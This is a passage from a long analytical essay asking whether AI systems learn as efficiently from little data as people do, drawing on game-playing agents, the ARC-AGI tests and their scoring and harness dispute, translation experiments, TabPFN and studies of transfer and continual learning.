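Byrnes thinks that simulated practice should count when comparing machines with people. He imagines being told that AlphaZero needed only 100 real games to learn the rules and could have simulated the other 39,999,900. He would find this interesting but would still care about the 40 million, for the same reason that he counts every repetition of a text.

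By this standard, EfficientZero V2's two hours are an underestimate. In simulated robot-control tasks, it generates 32 imagined situations for each real decision. At that rate, two hours of Atari would add nearly sixty hours of imagined play, and searching again through old recordings would add more.

One reply is that people may also practise in their imagination without noticing. The LessWrong essay mentions hippocampal replay, in which the brain repeats patterns of activity from earlier experiences. In resting and sleeping rats, the replay runs many times faster than the original events. A commenter asked Byrnes whether unconscious simulation could be orders of magnitude faster than real experience. He said he did not find this plausible but had no time to explain why. Nobody knows how much of human learning depends on replay.

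Byrnes accepts that imagined practice is valuable to an engineer who has plenty of computation but little data. For a robot that can injure people while it learns, only real mistakes matter. But imagined practice takes computation, so it counts against his guess that a single gaming chip would be enough to train human-level AI, unless people have a way to plan that takes much less computation.

The commenter who asked Byrnes about unconscious simulation also points out that people plan in steps of different sizes, which may reduce how much they need to simulate. A player thinks "get the key, then open the door" without imagining each button press, so two imagined steps can replace hundreds. Few world models can plan this way yet. An algorithm that did would need less computation as well as less data.

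### What human players already know

The human player in the Atari test had two hours of practice with the game but decades of experience with objects, falling and doors. In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, described earlier, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) disguised the things in a simple game, and people needed over twenty minutes to finish it instead of about two. They did worst when they could no longer tell which things were objects or rely on similar-looking things to behave alike. Many said they resorted to memorising moves.

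Human knowledge therefore gave players at least a tenfold advantage in this game. The true advantage is probably larger, because even in the hardest version the players still knew that objects continue to exist and that pressing a button would probably move something.

But this was one game, and its designers made it for people. *Learning to Play Video Games with Intuitive Physics Priors* (2024) points out that players of any age or language can easily understand classic games. These games, like languages and ledgers, fit what people already expect.

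If missing knowledge explains why machines learn games slowly, supplying it should help. Tsividis and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning*. Their program, EMPA, starts with built-in knowledge that games consist of objects, that these objects obey physical rules, and that some of them are agents with goals. It learns each game's particular rules by playing, and it explores by choosing actions that will reveal what causes what. On the games they tested, it learned about as fast as people.

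*Language and Experience* (Colas, Mills and colleagues, 2025) built on this approach and compared the resulting program with 120 people on ten games that were new to the players. The games show only coloured squares, so a player has to discover, for example, that yellow is deadly or that removing everything green wins the game. The program keeps 20 candidate theories, each a small computer program that specifies what every colour does and how to win or lose. It runs its own past actions through each theory and favours the theories that reproduce what happened. It then plans with the best theory, while also seeking out collisions for which the theories predict different outcomes.

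There are more than 10²⁰ possible theories of a game with five kinds of object, but halving that number about 66 times would leave only one, and a single fatal collision can rule out a great many. A program that starts from coloured dots on a screen, without the concept of an object, has far more possibilities to consider.

In nine of the ten games, the typical person finished all four levels within ten lives. The theory-based program did so in all ten games. An ordinary deep reinforcement-learning program finished no levels. Llama 3.1 70B, a language model instructed to reason and plan, finished the first level in three games and no later levels in any game. It dates from 2024 and is much weaker than current models, so its failure is weak evidence of what they could do.

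People and the program had different difficulties. In a game that required testing combinations of objects, a quarter of the people experimented as efficiently as the program, but 40 per cent finished fewer than two levels. In another, which required quick planning to protect allies, the typical person finished no levels and the program finished all four.

Colas and colleagues also let some players read advice from someone who had already played. The number of attempts people typically needed fell from 4 to 2.25, and the program's fell from 2.5 to 1.25. To use a message *L* along with its own experience *E*, the program rates each theory *T* by

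P(*T* | *E*, *L*) ∝ P(*E* | *T*) × P(*L* | *T*) × P(*T*).

The last factor favours simple theories. A language model supplies the middle factor, the probability that someone who believed the theory would have written that message. For example, someone who believes that yellow kills is likely to write "Avoid yellow". About one message in nine contained an error. When a message wrongly warned against green blocks, which were harmless, both the person and the program that read it avoided them for their first three lives.

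Much of the clerk's fast learning comes from advice like this. One sentence from a colleague can save her dozens of mistakes, but only if she already knows enough to understand it. Advice helped people least in games that depend on quick reactions, where they had to practise anyway.

### Prior knowledge or a better algorithm?

The theory-based program is not a fair measure of what priors alone can do, because it also differs from deep learning in how it learns. Byrnes made this point when a reader offered EMPA as evidence about the gap between deep learning and people. The 2024 agent in *Learning to Play Video Games with Intuitive Physics Priors* helps to separate the two. It had built-in categories for objects, according to what one can do with them, but no world model. Putting the results together gives this rough picture:

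| | No world model | World model |
|---|---|---|
| No built-in knowledge of objects | Deep reinforcement learning: no levels finished in ten lives | EfficientZero V2: better than a person on 15 of 26 games after two hours each |
| Built-in knowledge of objects | 2024 agent: faster than learning from pixels, slower than people | Theory-based programs: about as fast as people |

The results come from different games, so subtracting one entry from another would not give the exact share of each cause. But the pattern suggests that prior knowledge accounts for most of the human advantage in simple games, and for a factor of at least ten in the one case anyone has measured. Most of the rest seems to come from planning with a model and exploring on purpose. Known algorithms can do both, so these games give little reason to think that people rely on an undiscovered learning rule.

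That conclusion may not hold outside games, because the theory-based programs had unusually good priors. Colas and colleagues wrote their games in a language for describing simple video games, and their program searched for theories in the same language, so the correct rules were always among the possibilities. The program also received a list of objects and did not have to find them on the screen. Colas and colleagues say that extending the method to the real world would require better ways to write programs automatically and to choose among them. Nobody can list in advance all the kinds of objects and rules in an office or a hospital. A universal learner would have to acquire such priors from general experience and then apply them to something unfamiliar, such as the games in ARC-AGI-3, a newer test that gives players no instructions.

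## ARC-AGI, a test of learning from few examples

ARC-AGI is a series of tests that François Chollet, an AI researcher, started in 2019 to measure how well a machine learns a task that is new to it. His paper *On the Measure of Intelligence* introduced the first version and argued that AI researchers were wrong to judge programs by their skill. A developer can bring a program to almost any level of skill at one task by giving it enough data or built-in knowledge. AlphaZero's strength at chess, for example, gives little idea of how fast it would learn something else.

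Chollet defined intelligence instead as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills. In words, his formula is

(skill reached × difficulty of generalising) / (prior knowledge + experience),

averaged over a range of tasks. He counts prior knowledge and experience by how much they shorten the shortest program that solves the task, so irrelevant knowledge doesn't lower a learner's score. Suppose two learners reach the same skill at a task. Both start with a tenth of the information needed to solve it, but one takes in another nine-tenths from practice and the other only four-tenths. The denominators are 1.0 and 0.5, so the learner that needed less practice scores twice as high.

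Nobody can calculate this exactly, because no general procedure finds the shortest program for a task. ARC-AGI is a practical substitute, designed to keep the denominator constant by using puzzles that need little prior knowledge and come with very few examples.

### A puzzle with two examples

Each puzzle in the first two versions consists of pairs of coloured grids, each with an input and an output. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 82 approaches to the test, describes several of these puzzles. In one, the input contains straight red lines, and the output has a light-blue diamond around each line. The solver sees two such pairs and then a new grid with lines but no diamonds.

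To draw the diamonds, she has to notice that each red line is an axis of symmetry. The blue area is widest along the line, narrows with distance from it, and looks the same on both sides. Copying the diamonds from the examples would not help, because the new grid arranges the lines differently. She gets two attempts, and an answer with a single wrong cell counts as a failure.

The puzzles rely on what developmental psychologists call core knowledge, such as the ideas that objects hold together and persist, that some things pursue goals, and that shapes can be symmetrical or lie inside one another. Solving them doesn't require the ability to read or any knowledge of history.

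### Three versions

Chollet and Mike Knoop later founded the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests and offers prizes for solving them. The foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes the tests' history. People take about 30 seconds on average to solve a puzzle from ARC-AGI-1. The winner of a 2020 contest solved about 20 per cent of the puzzles by trying combinations of hand-written operations. For years, making language models larger barely helped. Scores rose in 2024, when some teams began to train their networks briefly on each puzzle's own examples before answering. OpenAI's o1 and o3, models that reason at length before they answer, also did far better than earlier language models.

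ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, keeps the grids but combines several rules in each puzzle, which takes people about five minutes to solve. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small turn-based games on a grid of 64 by 64 cells. The player has at most five keys, an undo button and the option to click on a cell, and gets no explanation of the controls, the rules or the goal.

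The designers wanted every game to be new. They considered two games probably too similar if one program could solve both and was at least 50 per cent shorter than two separate solutions combined. They also aimed to reject any level that a player pressing buttons at random would solve more than once in 10,000 tries. The full set has 135 games, of which 25 are public and the rest secret.

ARC Prize often states that humans can solve 100 per cent of its tasks, but this does not mean that a typical person can solve them all. Ten people tried each ARC-AGI-3 game, and the designers kept the game if at least two of them finished every level. On ARC-AGI-2, the average tester solved 60 per cent of the puzzles, according to Vahdati and colleagues.

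### Counting moves

ARC-AGI-3 comes closer to Chollet's definition than the earlier versions, because its score depends on how much experience a player needs. If a program finishes a level in *a* actions and the human baseline is *h*, it scores

(*h*/*a*)²

for that level. The baseline is roughly the median number of actions among the people who finished the level. A program that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25 per cent, and one that takes ten times as many would get 1 per cent. To save money, ARC Prize stops official runs at five times the baseline. The ratio *h*/*a* cannot count for more than 1.15, so a lucky shortcut on one level doesn't make up for much elsewhere.

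Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the last is worth five times as much as the first. Suppose a program finishes the first three levels with twice the human number of actions and then gets stuck. It scores

(1 + 2 + 3) × 0.25 / 15 = 10 per cent

for the game. If it had matched people on those three levels, it would have scored 40 per cent. A score of 30 per cent therefore doesn't mean that a program solved 30 per cent of the games.

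### Eighteen months of results

The leading models' scores on the two harder versions rose quickly:

| Date | Model | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3, standard conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | o3 | 3.0% | |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% | |
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 68.8% | 0.50% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 92.5% | 7.8% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 90.4% | 30.2% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | | 62.7% |

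The company Poetiq built a system around Google's Gemini 3 Pro that repeatedly revised its own answers. In December 2025, ARC Prize also reported that this system scored 54 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, at a cost of about $30 a puzzle, compared with $2.20 for Opus 4.5. The 0.50 per cent for Opus 4.6 comes from a table that the foundation revised in April. Opus 5 then finished five public games that no model had beaten before, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026).

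GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 with a different harness, the software that shows the model each new screen, keeps its records and passes on its moves. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports both scores, and the change of harness explains the difference.

### The dispute over the harness

ARC Prize at first refused to count any score that depended on a specially built harness. A programmer who knows the games can put so much strategy into the harness that the model has little left to learn. The foundation demonstrated this with its Human Intelligence Harness, which scored 95.3 per cent on the public games, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*.

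Its designers also found that such harnesses do not carry over well from one game to another. They hired researchers to build general-looking harnesses around three public games and tested them on the others. One harness raised Opus 4.6's score from 0 to 97.1 per cent on a variant of one game, but on another game the model scored 0 with or without it.

OpenAI objected in July 2026 that the official harness was holding its models back. Its models reason privately before each move, and the harness discarded this reasoning after the move. It also deleted the oldest part of a game's record once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. GPT-5.6 Sol could see its recent moves and brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again at every turn. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports what happened when OpenAI's engineers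 kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it. On the public games, the score rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and the model produced a sixth as much text.

ARC Prize now reports two results. In its standard harness, a model keeps only the notes it writes. The "provider adapter" uses features designed by the model's developer to also keep the private reasoning between moves and condense long records. Astra did better with the adapter at every setting. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that it scored 96.7 per cent even with its reasoning effort set to none. The article also corrects a widespread comparison, which TNW itself had published, between Astra's 99.9 per cent with the adapter and Sol's 7.8 per cent without it.

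OpenAI has the better argument about what its models can learn. The adapter lets a model remember its earlier reasoning between moves, as human testers do, without giving it a strategy. Under the standard harness, a model is closer to Patel's saxophone pupils, who have only the notes that the last pupil left. But the standard harness gives a fairer comparison between companies, since every model gets the same software. ARC Prize also thinks that a future AGI should manage with its own notes. Outsiders can read those notes, but not the private reasoning that the adapter preserves.

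### Has pretraining produced a fast learner?

With the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels and about half as many per level on average. ARC Prize found that once a leading model understands a game's rules, it usually plays about as efficiently as people do. It had expected models to keep needing many more actions than people even after they could finish the games.

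Astra's notes give some idea of how it did this. It invented a shorthand for the positions of objects, the effects of each control and the remaining steps, which amounts to a small symbolic world model. In a separate test that let it run code, it wrote programs for a maze game with guards. The first found routes, later ones handled combat and predicted the guards' patrols, and another checked Astra's predictions against the screen.

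These results suggest that a model can acquire useful priors from pretraining and apply them to unfamiliar games. The theory-based game programs got such priors from their designers. If the games were new to Astra, it learned each one from less experience than a typical successful human player did.

The test's puzzles may not have been entirely new in kind. A developer can ask a model to invent similar puzzles, solve them, check the answers automatically and train on the reasoning that worked. Repeating this could yield millions of puzzles, enough to cover the likely test questions so densely that the model would have little left to work out. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper concludes that something like this happened with the first two versions of the test, intentionally or not. Part of its evidence is that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, given a grid of numbers and no mention of ARC, reasoned about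 the cells using the colours that ARC assigns to those numbers.

That is good evidence that Gemini had seen ARC material, but weaker evidence of how much this helped. For ARC-AGI-3 there is only suspicion. The news site The Decoder considers targeted data and reinforcement learning plausible causes of Opus 5's improvement, which it says Anthropic has not explained. The secret games are deliberately different from the public ones, so memorising the public games would not be enough, though practising on thousands of invented games might be. OpenAI points out that GPT-5.6 Sol also beat a daily challenge in *Slay the Spire 2*, a game released after the model's training data ended. But the game is a sequel, and people had written a great deal about the original.

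### Is it a test of vision?

*ARC Is a Vision Problem!*, a 2025 paper, treats the puzzles as a task of transforming pictures rather than a test of abstract reasoning. A person immediately sees the diamond around a red line. A language model usually receives the grid as rows of numbers, where vertically adjacent cells may be dozens of numbers apart. On this view, low scores may reflect poor spatial perception, and a network with the right built-in assumptions about images could do well without being a good general learner.

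Perception is a reasonable concern with the static grids, but it does not explain the early failures on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 4.6 received the screens in the same format when it scored 0 and when it scored 97.1 per cent with a hand-made harness. It could evidently read the screen but lacked a good strategy.

Small networks provide another reason not to treat a score on ARC-AGI-1 as a measure of general ability. Vahdati and colleagues report two that learned without any pretraining on human writing:

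| Network | Parameters | Score on ARC-AGI-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Tiny Recursive Model | 7 million | 45% |
| CompressARC | 76,000 | 20–34% |

The Tiny Recursive Model applies the same small network repeatedly to improve its answer. It is about 700,000 times smaller than a frontier model, based on Patel's estimate that a frontier model has 5 trillion parameters. CompressARC trains on the individual puzzle it is solving and searches for a short description of the examples, on the principle that the shortest description will also give the right answer for the new grid. It is a practical method related to Solomonoff induction.

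CompressARC is the more interesting of these for learning from little data, because it solved at least a fifth of the puzzles with almost no earlier experience. This supports the idea that a preference for short descriptions can replace a good deal of data. But its designers built the architecture around ARC's grids, so the design itself contains some prior knowledge. The Tiny Recursive Model has a less specialised design, since it has also learned to solve hard Sudoku puzzles and mazes, though it needed separate training for each.

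### Rules that build on one another

Vahdati and colleagues found that scores fell by a factor of two to three from ARC-AGI-1 to ARC-AGI-2 for programs that search for rules, for neural networks and for mixtures of the two. They attribute the fall to a fundamental weakness in combining rules. A puzzle might require a solver to find the largest shape, recolour it, and then use the new colour to decide where everything else should move, so a mistake at one step makes the later steps wrong too.

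Newer models have beaten the survey's top scores. In the survey, Opus 4.6 scored 93.0 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 and 68.8 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, and Gemini 3 Deep Think scored 84.6 per cent on ARC-AGI-2. Opus 5 has since scored 97.5 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 and 90.4 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, a drop of only about 7 per cent between the two versions. The survey's 13 per cent for ARC-AGI-3 came from a 2025 preview with a handful of games and is not comparable with later scores.

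The large drop might not have reflected a special weakness. Suppose a puzzle on ARC-AGI-1 takes one step and a puzzle on ARC-AGI-2 takes four. A program that gets each step right 80 per cent of the time would solve 80 per cent of the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles and 0.8⁴, or 41 per cent, of the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. At 97.5 per cent a step, it would still solve 90 per cent of the four-step puzzles. Real puzzles vary in length, so the close match with Opus 5 is partly luck. But ordinary errors that compound over several steps can produce a twofold drop, which shrinks as a model becomes more reliable.

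The survey still gives reason for caution about the leading models. They narrowed the gap at a much higher cost per puzzle than the contest entries, and nobody outside the companies knows how much similar material the models were trained on. The best entry within the contest's limits on computation scored 24 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, after training on hundreds of thousands of artificial examples.

### What the score leaves out of the bill

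ARC-AGI-3 counts only actions, so a model can think for any length of time between moves. The 99.9 per cent run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 a game. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 for each game finished. It estimates that the energy a brain uses would cost less than a tenth of a cent as electricity.

These costs may fall. On ARC-AGI-1, the cost of a leading result fell from about $4,500 a puzzle to $12 in a year, although Vahdati and colleagues attribute much of the drop to running fewer attempts in parallel. Cost affects whether engineers can afford a universal learner, but an expensive learner could still learn from little data.

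Earlier practice matters more here because Chollet's formula divides by prior knowledge as well as experience, and ARC-AGI can only try to keep prior knowledge equal. A person and a pretrained model both bring more than core knowledge to the test, and nobody can measure how much of the extra knowledge is relevant. In the bookkeeping example, learner B likewise needed only 100 invoices at the new firm but 50,100 in all. Astra needs about half as many actions as people once a game begins, but its developer used a vast amount of data to prepare it. If that data included many similar games, Chollet's formula would count them in the denominator.

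The amount of data needed to train a model may not matter to a company that can reuse the model many times, but it matters a great deal for judging whether the learning algorithm is as good as the brain's. ARC-AGI-3 gives strong evidence that a trained model can learn some new tasks from little experience, but hardly any evidence about how much data the algorithm needed to produce such a model.

### Twenty minutes on a small grid

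The ARC Prize Foundation defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, which is nearly the standard in question here. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that when Astra came out, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested people might one day date the creation of AGI to about that time, and perhaps to that model. The foundation declined to call Astra AGI and noted that the games have fixed rules and definite endings, unlike most of the real world.

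The designers removed much of what makes human tasks hard so that they could compare people and machines fairly. The games contain no language or customs, both of which fill an accounts clerk's work. The grid changes only when the player moves, so quick reactions and physical skill don't matter. A player can restart a level after a mistake, but a surgeon or a driver cannot start over. Every level has a way to win, whereas someone founding a company has to decide what counts as success and may wait years to find out whether they achieved it.

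The games are also short, designed for sessions of about twenty minutes, and people finished most of their successful attempts in less than half that time. A model can keep everything it learns about such a game in its notes and recent reasoning, without changing its weights. No ARC-AGI game lasts long enough to show whether a model could build up knowledge the way a clerk does over her first year, from thousands of small corrections.

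## Teaching a trained language model a new skill

A clerk starts her job after a childhood and years of schooling. If pretraining gives a language model something similar, a fair comparison counts only the additional data each needs to learn the next skill. A developer can teach a trained model by putting examples in the prompt, fine-tuning it on demonstrations, or rewarding it for correct answers.

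### Prompts, demonstrations and rewards

In-context learning teaches a model through its prompt, without changing its weights. Olsson and colleagues found circuits that do this. The simplest finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the probability of the token that followed it. Given "Acme 4100, Bolt 5200, Acme", the model predicts 4100. In-context learning takes only a few seconds, but its effect ends with the session.

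Fine-tuning on demonstrations changes the model's weights. An expert writes a good answer, the model predicts it one token at a time, and training makes each of the expert's tokens more probable.

Reinforcement learning needs only a way to check answers. The model attempts a problem several times and a program scores each attempt. In a common version, an attempt with reward *r* gets the weight

*A* = (*r* − μ) / σ,

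where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. Suppose that two of eight attempts to balance a ledger succeed and earn a reward of 1, while the others earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each success gets +1.7 and each failure −0.6. Training then makes the tokens of the successful attempts more probable and those of the failures less so.

If all eight attempts fail, every *A* is zero and the model learns nothing. A model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts needs about a thousand attempts to get one success to learn from. This is why developers have the model attempt each task so many times, and often start with expert demonstrations. The pass or fail result of each attempt also provides at most one bit of information, and only about 0.01 bits on average when one attempt in a thousand passes. The clerk gets far more information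 from a colleague who points out which figure she copied wrongly.

*Reinforcement Learning Elicits Contextual Learning of Unseen Language Translation* (Šnajdr, Vamvas and colleagues, 2026) compared all of these methods on languages with very little written material. The researchers used Qwen3-4B, a small open model with 4 billion parameters. Each prompt contained dictionary entries, a few translated sentences and, where available, passages from a grammar. They fine-tuned one copy of the model on about 23,600 sentence pairs and trained another on the same pairs by reinforcement learning. The reward was chrF, which measures from 0 to 100 how closely a translation's letter sequences match those of a reference translation.

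| | Four varieties of Romansh used in training | Five unrelated languages |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 34 | 18 |
| Fine-tuned on demonstrations | 60 | 9 |
| Reinforcement learning | 52 | 27 |

Fine-tuning taught the model the most about the languages in the training data, but it halved the score on the other languages. The fine-tuned model still scored 46 without the dictionary and examples, so it had stored much of its Romansh in its weights. Reinforcement learning taught the model less Romansh but made it better at using a dictionary for a language it had never seen. A second small model showed the same pattern.

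### Hundreds of experts for one skill

In *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, a November 2025 interview with Patel, Ilya Sutskever said that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". Sutskever co-founded OpenAI and now runs the AI company Safe Superintelligence. He described two students of competitive programming, one who practises for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best, and another who practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Most people would expect the second to have the better career. Sutskever thinks models are like the first student, but more extreme, because developers train them on every contest problem they can find and then generate more.

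He also suspects that developers choose training tasks that resemble the public tests, perhaps without meaning to, and that test scores therefore overstate what models can do. His example is a model that fixes a bug by introducing a second one, then fixes the second by bringing back the first.

Evolution may have given people strong priors for seeing and moving, but it is unlikely to have done so for mathematics or programming, which are too recent. People still learn these well, so Sutskever infers that they have a better learning algorithm rather than a more elaborate prior. He said he had ideas about what that algorithm is but could not discuss them.

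The inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because programming languages, like ledgers, may suit priors that people already have. His company's prospects also depend partly on whether methods better than the current ones exist.

In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel takes his evidence from what developers buy. He mentions job advertisements for specialists who turn old documents into polished Word files and for lawyers who write realistic securities filings. He asks readers to imagine needing two decades of courses, hundreds of professors and millions of practice tasks to learn to polish a Word file.

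He also argues that data drives most recent progress, because open models trail the best closed ones by only about four months. A rival can collect a model's answers and train on them, but cannot copy its training methods that way. The short gap is weaker evidence, since rivals can also learn those methods from published research and by hiring each other's staff.

The number of experts reflects how much data developers use, which may be more than a model needs to become competent. A company that sells one model to millions of customers wants it to handle unusual documents too, and the last few percentage points of reliability may require most of the data. A better test would be to give a model one expert's lessons and measure how much it learned. But if models could learn from as little data as people do, developers would have little reason to pay for so much material on routine skills.

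### A language from one book

The best-known evidence that trained models learn quickly comes from tests of translation with Kalamang, a language of Indonesian Papua. According to *LLMs for Translation* (2025), it has fewer than 200 speakers and no presence on the internet, so a model has to learn it from the prompt. *SIEVE* (2026) describes one version of the test, which gives the model about 50,000 tokens of grammar and word lists and about 375 translated sentences.

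*Testing the Limits of Machine Translation from One Book* (2025) recounts the early results. The researchers who introduced the test in 2023 reported a chrF score of 45.8 for translation from English into Kalamang. In early 2024, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, which could take in the whole grammar book at once, reached 59.1, better than the human score. *Evaluating In-Context Translation with Synchronous Context-Free Grammar Transduction* (2026) explains that the human did not speak Kalamang and worked from the same materials.

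The grammar may have contributed little, although people often describe this as learning a language from a grammar book. *Reasoning over Grammar* (2026) cites earlier work in which grammatical information did not improve translation and asking the model to reason step by step made it worse. Šnajdr and colleagues trained and tested their small model with different parts of the material missing. Its score for translating into Kalamang was 35 with everything, 33 without the grammar, 27 without the example sentences and 26 without the dictionary. It apparently looked up words and imitated sentences. The leading models of 2026 are far stronger than this model or Gemini 1.5 Pro and may get more out of a grammar.

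*CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested learning from a single reading more broadly. Experts wrote 500 sets of new material and 1,899 tasks that depend on them. The material included the laws of a fictional country, an invented programming language and manuals for products that don't exist. Ten leading models of late 2025 solved an average of 17.2 per cent of the tasks, and the best, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7 per cent. One model tested without the material solved under 1 per cent, so the models were learning something from it.

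The scoring makes the models look worse than they were. Each task has 16.6 criteria on average, and an answer fails if it misses any of them. A model that met each criterion 92 per cent of the time, independently of the others, would pass about 25 per cent of the tasks.

In one task, Gemini 3 Pro received the documentation for a programming interface that controls delivery drones. A user asked for an urgent delivery of hazardous material and told it to skip the safety checks by calling a function that does not exist. Gemini had learned much of the interface from one reading, but not reliably enough to run a delivery. It correctly refused to use the nonexistent function, but its program left out the compulsory request for airspace and did not fill in which drone to send or where.

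The models did worst on tasks that required working out a rule from experimental data or a simulation, solving 11.8 per cent of them. Dou and colleagues compare models with one another rather than with people, so their results show that models learn imperfectly from one reading, but don't show that people would do better.

### Training a network to learn

A network with frozen weights can learn from its prompt because of meta-learning, or learning to learn. A slow outer process adjusts the weights over many tasks, producing a network that can quickly learn a new one from its input. Pretraining does this as a by-product. Many documents introduce a name, notation or pattern near the beginning and use it later, so a network that learns these as it reads will predict the text better.

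TabPFN, from the company Prior Labs, does it on purpose for tables of data. A user gives it a table in which some rows lack an entry, such as whether a customer repaid a loan, and it fills in the missing entries. *Topological Signatures of Context-Level Reliability in TabPFN* (2026) explains that it does this in a single pass, without any training on that table. Its outer training repeats these steps:

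1. A program invents a random causal model in which some columns influence others.
2. It generates a table from the model and hides some of the entries.
3. The network reads the rest of the table and predicts the hidden entries.
4. Training adjusts the weights to make the true entries more probable, and the program invents a new table.

As in Li and Teng's analysis, the best possible network would take a weighted vote, here over the causal models. Suppose that three-quarters of the invented tables follow rule A and the rest follow rule B, and that each rule gives the right answer 90 per cent of the time. The network sees four rows on which the rules disagree, and three of them favour B. These rows are 81 times as likely under B as under A:

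(0.9³ × 0.1) / (0.1³ × 0.9) = 81.

A was three times as likely at the start, so the odds are now 27 to 1 in favour of B. Training pushes the network towards this calculation, which nobody programs in, because any other answer does worse on average.

Researchers compare such methods on TabArena, a collection of 51 real datasets with 748 to 150,000 rows (*Test-Time Compute for Tabular Foundation Models*, 2026). In Prior Labs' own report, *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), a version of the network that does extra computation for each table ranks first of 89 methods. The basic version takes a fifth as long as AutoGluon, a system that tunes and combines many conventional methods, and scores 130 Elo points higher. On the usual Elo scale, that lead means it should win about 68 per cent of comparisons between the two. The largest table the network could handle grew from 1,000 rows to a million in a few years.

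A fast pass doesn't by itself mean that a network learns from few examples. *Closing the Context Gap* (2026) notes that the performance of such networks depends heavily on how many rows they are given. But TabPFN usually performs better than its rivals when given the same rows, and developers can generate as many synthetic training tables as their computing budget allows. A slow outer process can therefore produce a learner that needs few examples, without using much real data.

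What such a network can learn depends on the tasks it trained on. Conventional networks tuned for each dataset still do better than TabPFN-3.5 on very large tables, and when the test rows come from a later period than the training rows or from a group missing in training, such as a new hospital. TabPFN-3.5 narrowed these gaps, partly because Prior Labs added more grouped data to the invented tables used for training. It matched the tuned networks on tables of up to 100,000 rows.

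In principle, a general fast learner could arise in the same way if the outer training covered tasks as varied as human work. But a program that generates realistic offices is much harder to write than one that generates causal models. Text describes a huge range of tasks, and GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 suggest that training on text, together with reinforcement learning, helps a lot with short games. For a model to learn jobs that weren't in the outer training, its gains from practising some tasks would have to carry over to very different ones.

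### Does practice at one skill improve others?

Several experiments from 2025 and 2026 use reinforcement learning to train small models on one kind of task, then test them on others. *REASONING GYM* (2025) did this with a 3-billion-parameter model on families of puzzles, running each combination three times. Training on games improved performance on algebra by 21.8 per cent, and training on logic improved performance on a set of pattern-recognition tasks by 13.3 per cent.

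Other results are less encouraging. In *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025), training on mathematics raised a model's average score on puzzles from 9 to 24 but made it worse at programming. *When Domains Interact* (2026) found that a 4-billion-parameter model gained about 20 percentage points on a mathematics test whatever it was trained on, while its logic and puzzle scores improved mainly when it was trained on logic and puzzles. The two results conflict on whether other training helps with puzzles, so the effect probably depends on the model and the test.

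Language models improve at mathematics so easily that the gains may not reflect new mathematical knowledge. In *Where and What to Reward?* (2026), rewarding a model for good replies to chat messages improved its mathematics almost as much as training on mathematics did. Since chatting is unlikely to teach mathematics, the model probably knew much of it from pretraining, and the rewards may have taught it to work more carefully or to put its answers in the required form. By contrast, training with rewards for checkable answers soon stopped improving the model's replies to open-ended requests.

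*Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) comes closer to separating better reasoning from learning the answer format. The researchers trained a model to find counterexamples to mathematical claims, then tested it on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. Reinforcement learning raised its score from 83 to 88 per cent, while fine-tuning on demonstrations alone lowered it to 82. Because the model already answered these problems in the right format, the gain probably reflects better reasoning, but it is small and in a closely related subject.

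The translation experiment is the most relevant because it tested whether a model had become better at learning. Without the dictionary and examples, the model that Šnajdr and colleagues trained by reinforcement learning scored 12 on the five unrelated languages, no better than the original model's 13. With them, it scored 27 and the original scored 18. Training had improved how the model used the material, not its knowledge of these languages. But translating one language is much more like translating another than mathematics is like managing an office. The developers of leading models train them on far more kinds of tasks than these experiments did, which may or may not make the benefits broader.

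### Keeping what it learns

A model that learned perfectly from its prompt would still run out of room. At Patel's rate of 2,000 words an hour, a clerk hears and reads about 21,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, so a prompt of a million tokens would be full after about nine weeks. Models also perform worse well before the prompt is full. Every model whose results Dou and colleagues broke down by length solved fewer tasks as the material got longer.

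Sutskever considers continual learning more important than having every skill in advance. He says a human being "lacks a huge amount of knowledge" and relies on learning as she goes. He would like to build an AI that resembles a brilliant fifteen-year-old who knows little but could learn to be a doctor or a programmer.

*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) describes continual learning with the update

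(θ′, *s*′) = *U*(θ, *s*, *e*),

where θ is the model's weights, *s* is whatever it keeps outside them, such as notes, and *e* is its latest experience. *U* is the procedure that turns the old weights and notes into new ones.

Changing θ can cause catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites what the network learned before. Researchers have known about this since 1989 and can reduce it by mixing old examples into the new training, by protecting the weights that matter most for earlier tasks, or by freezing the network and training a small addition to it. Frequently retraining a large model is also expensive, so most current agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools) keep θ fixed and learn by changing *s*.

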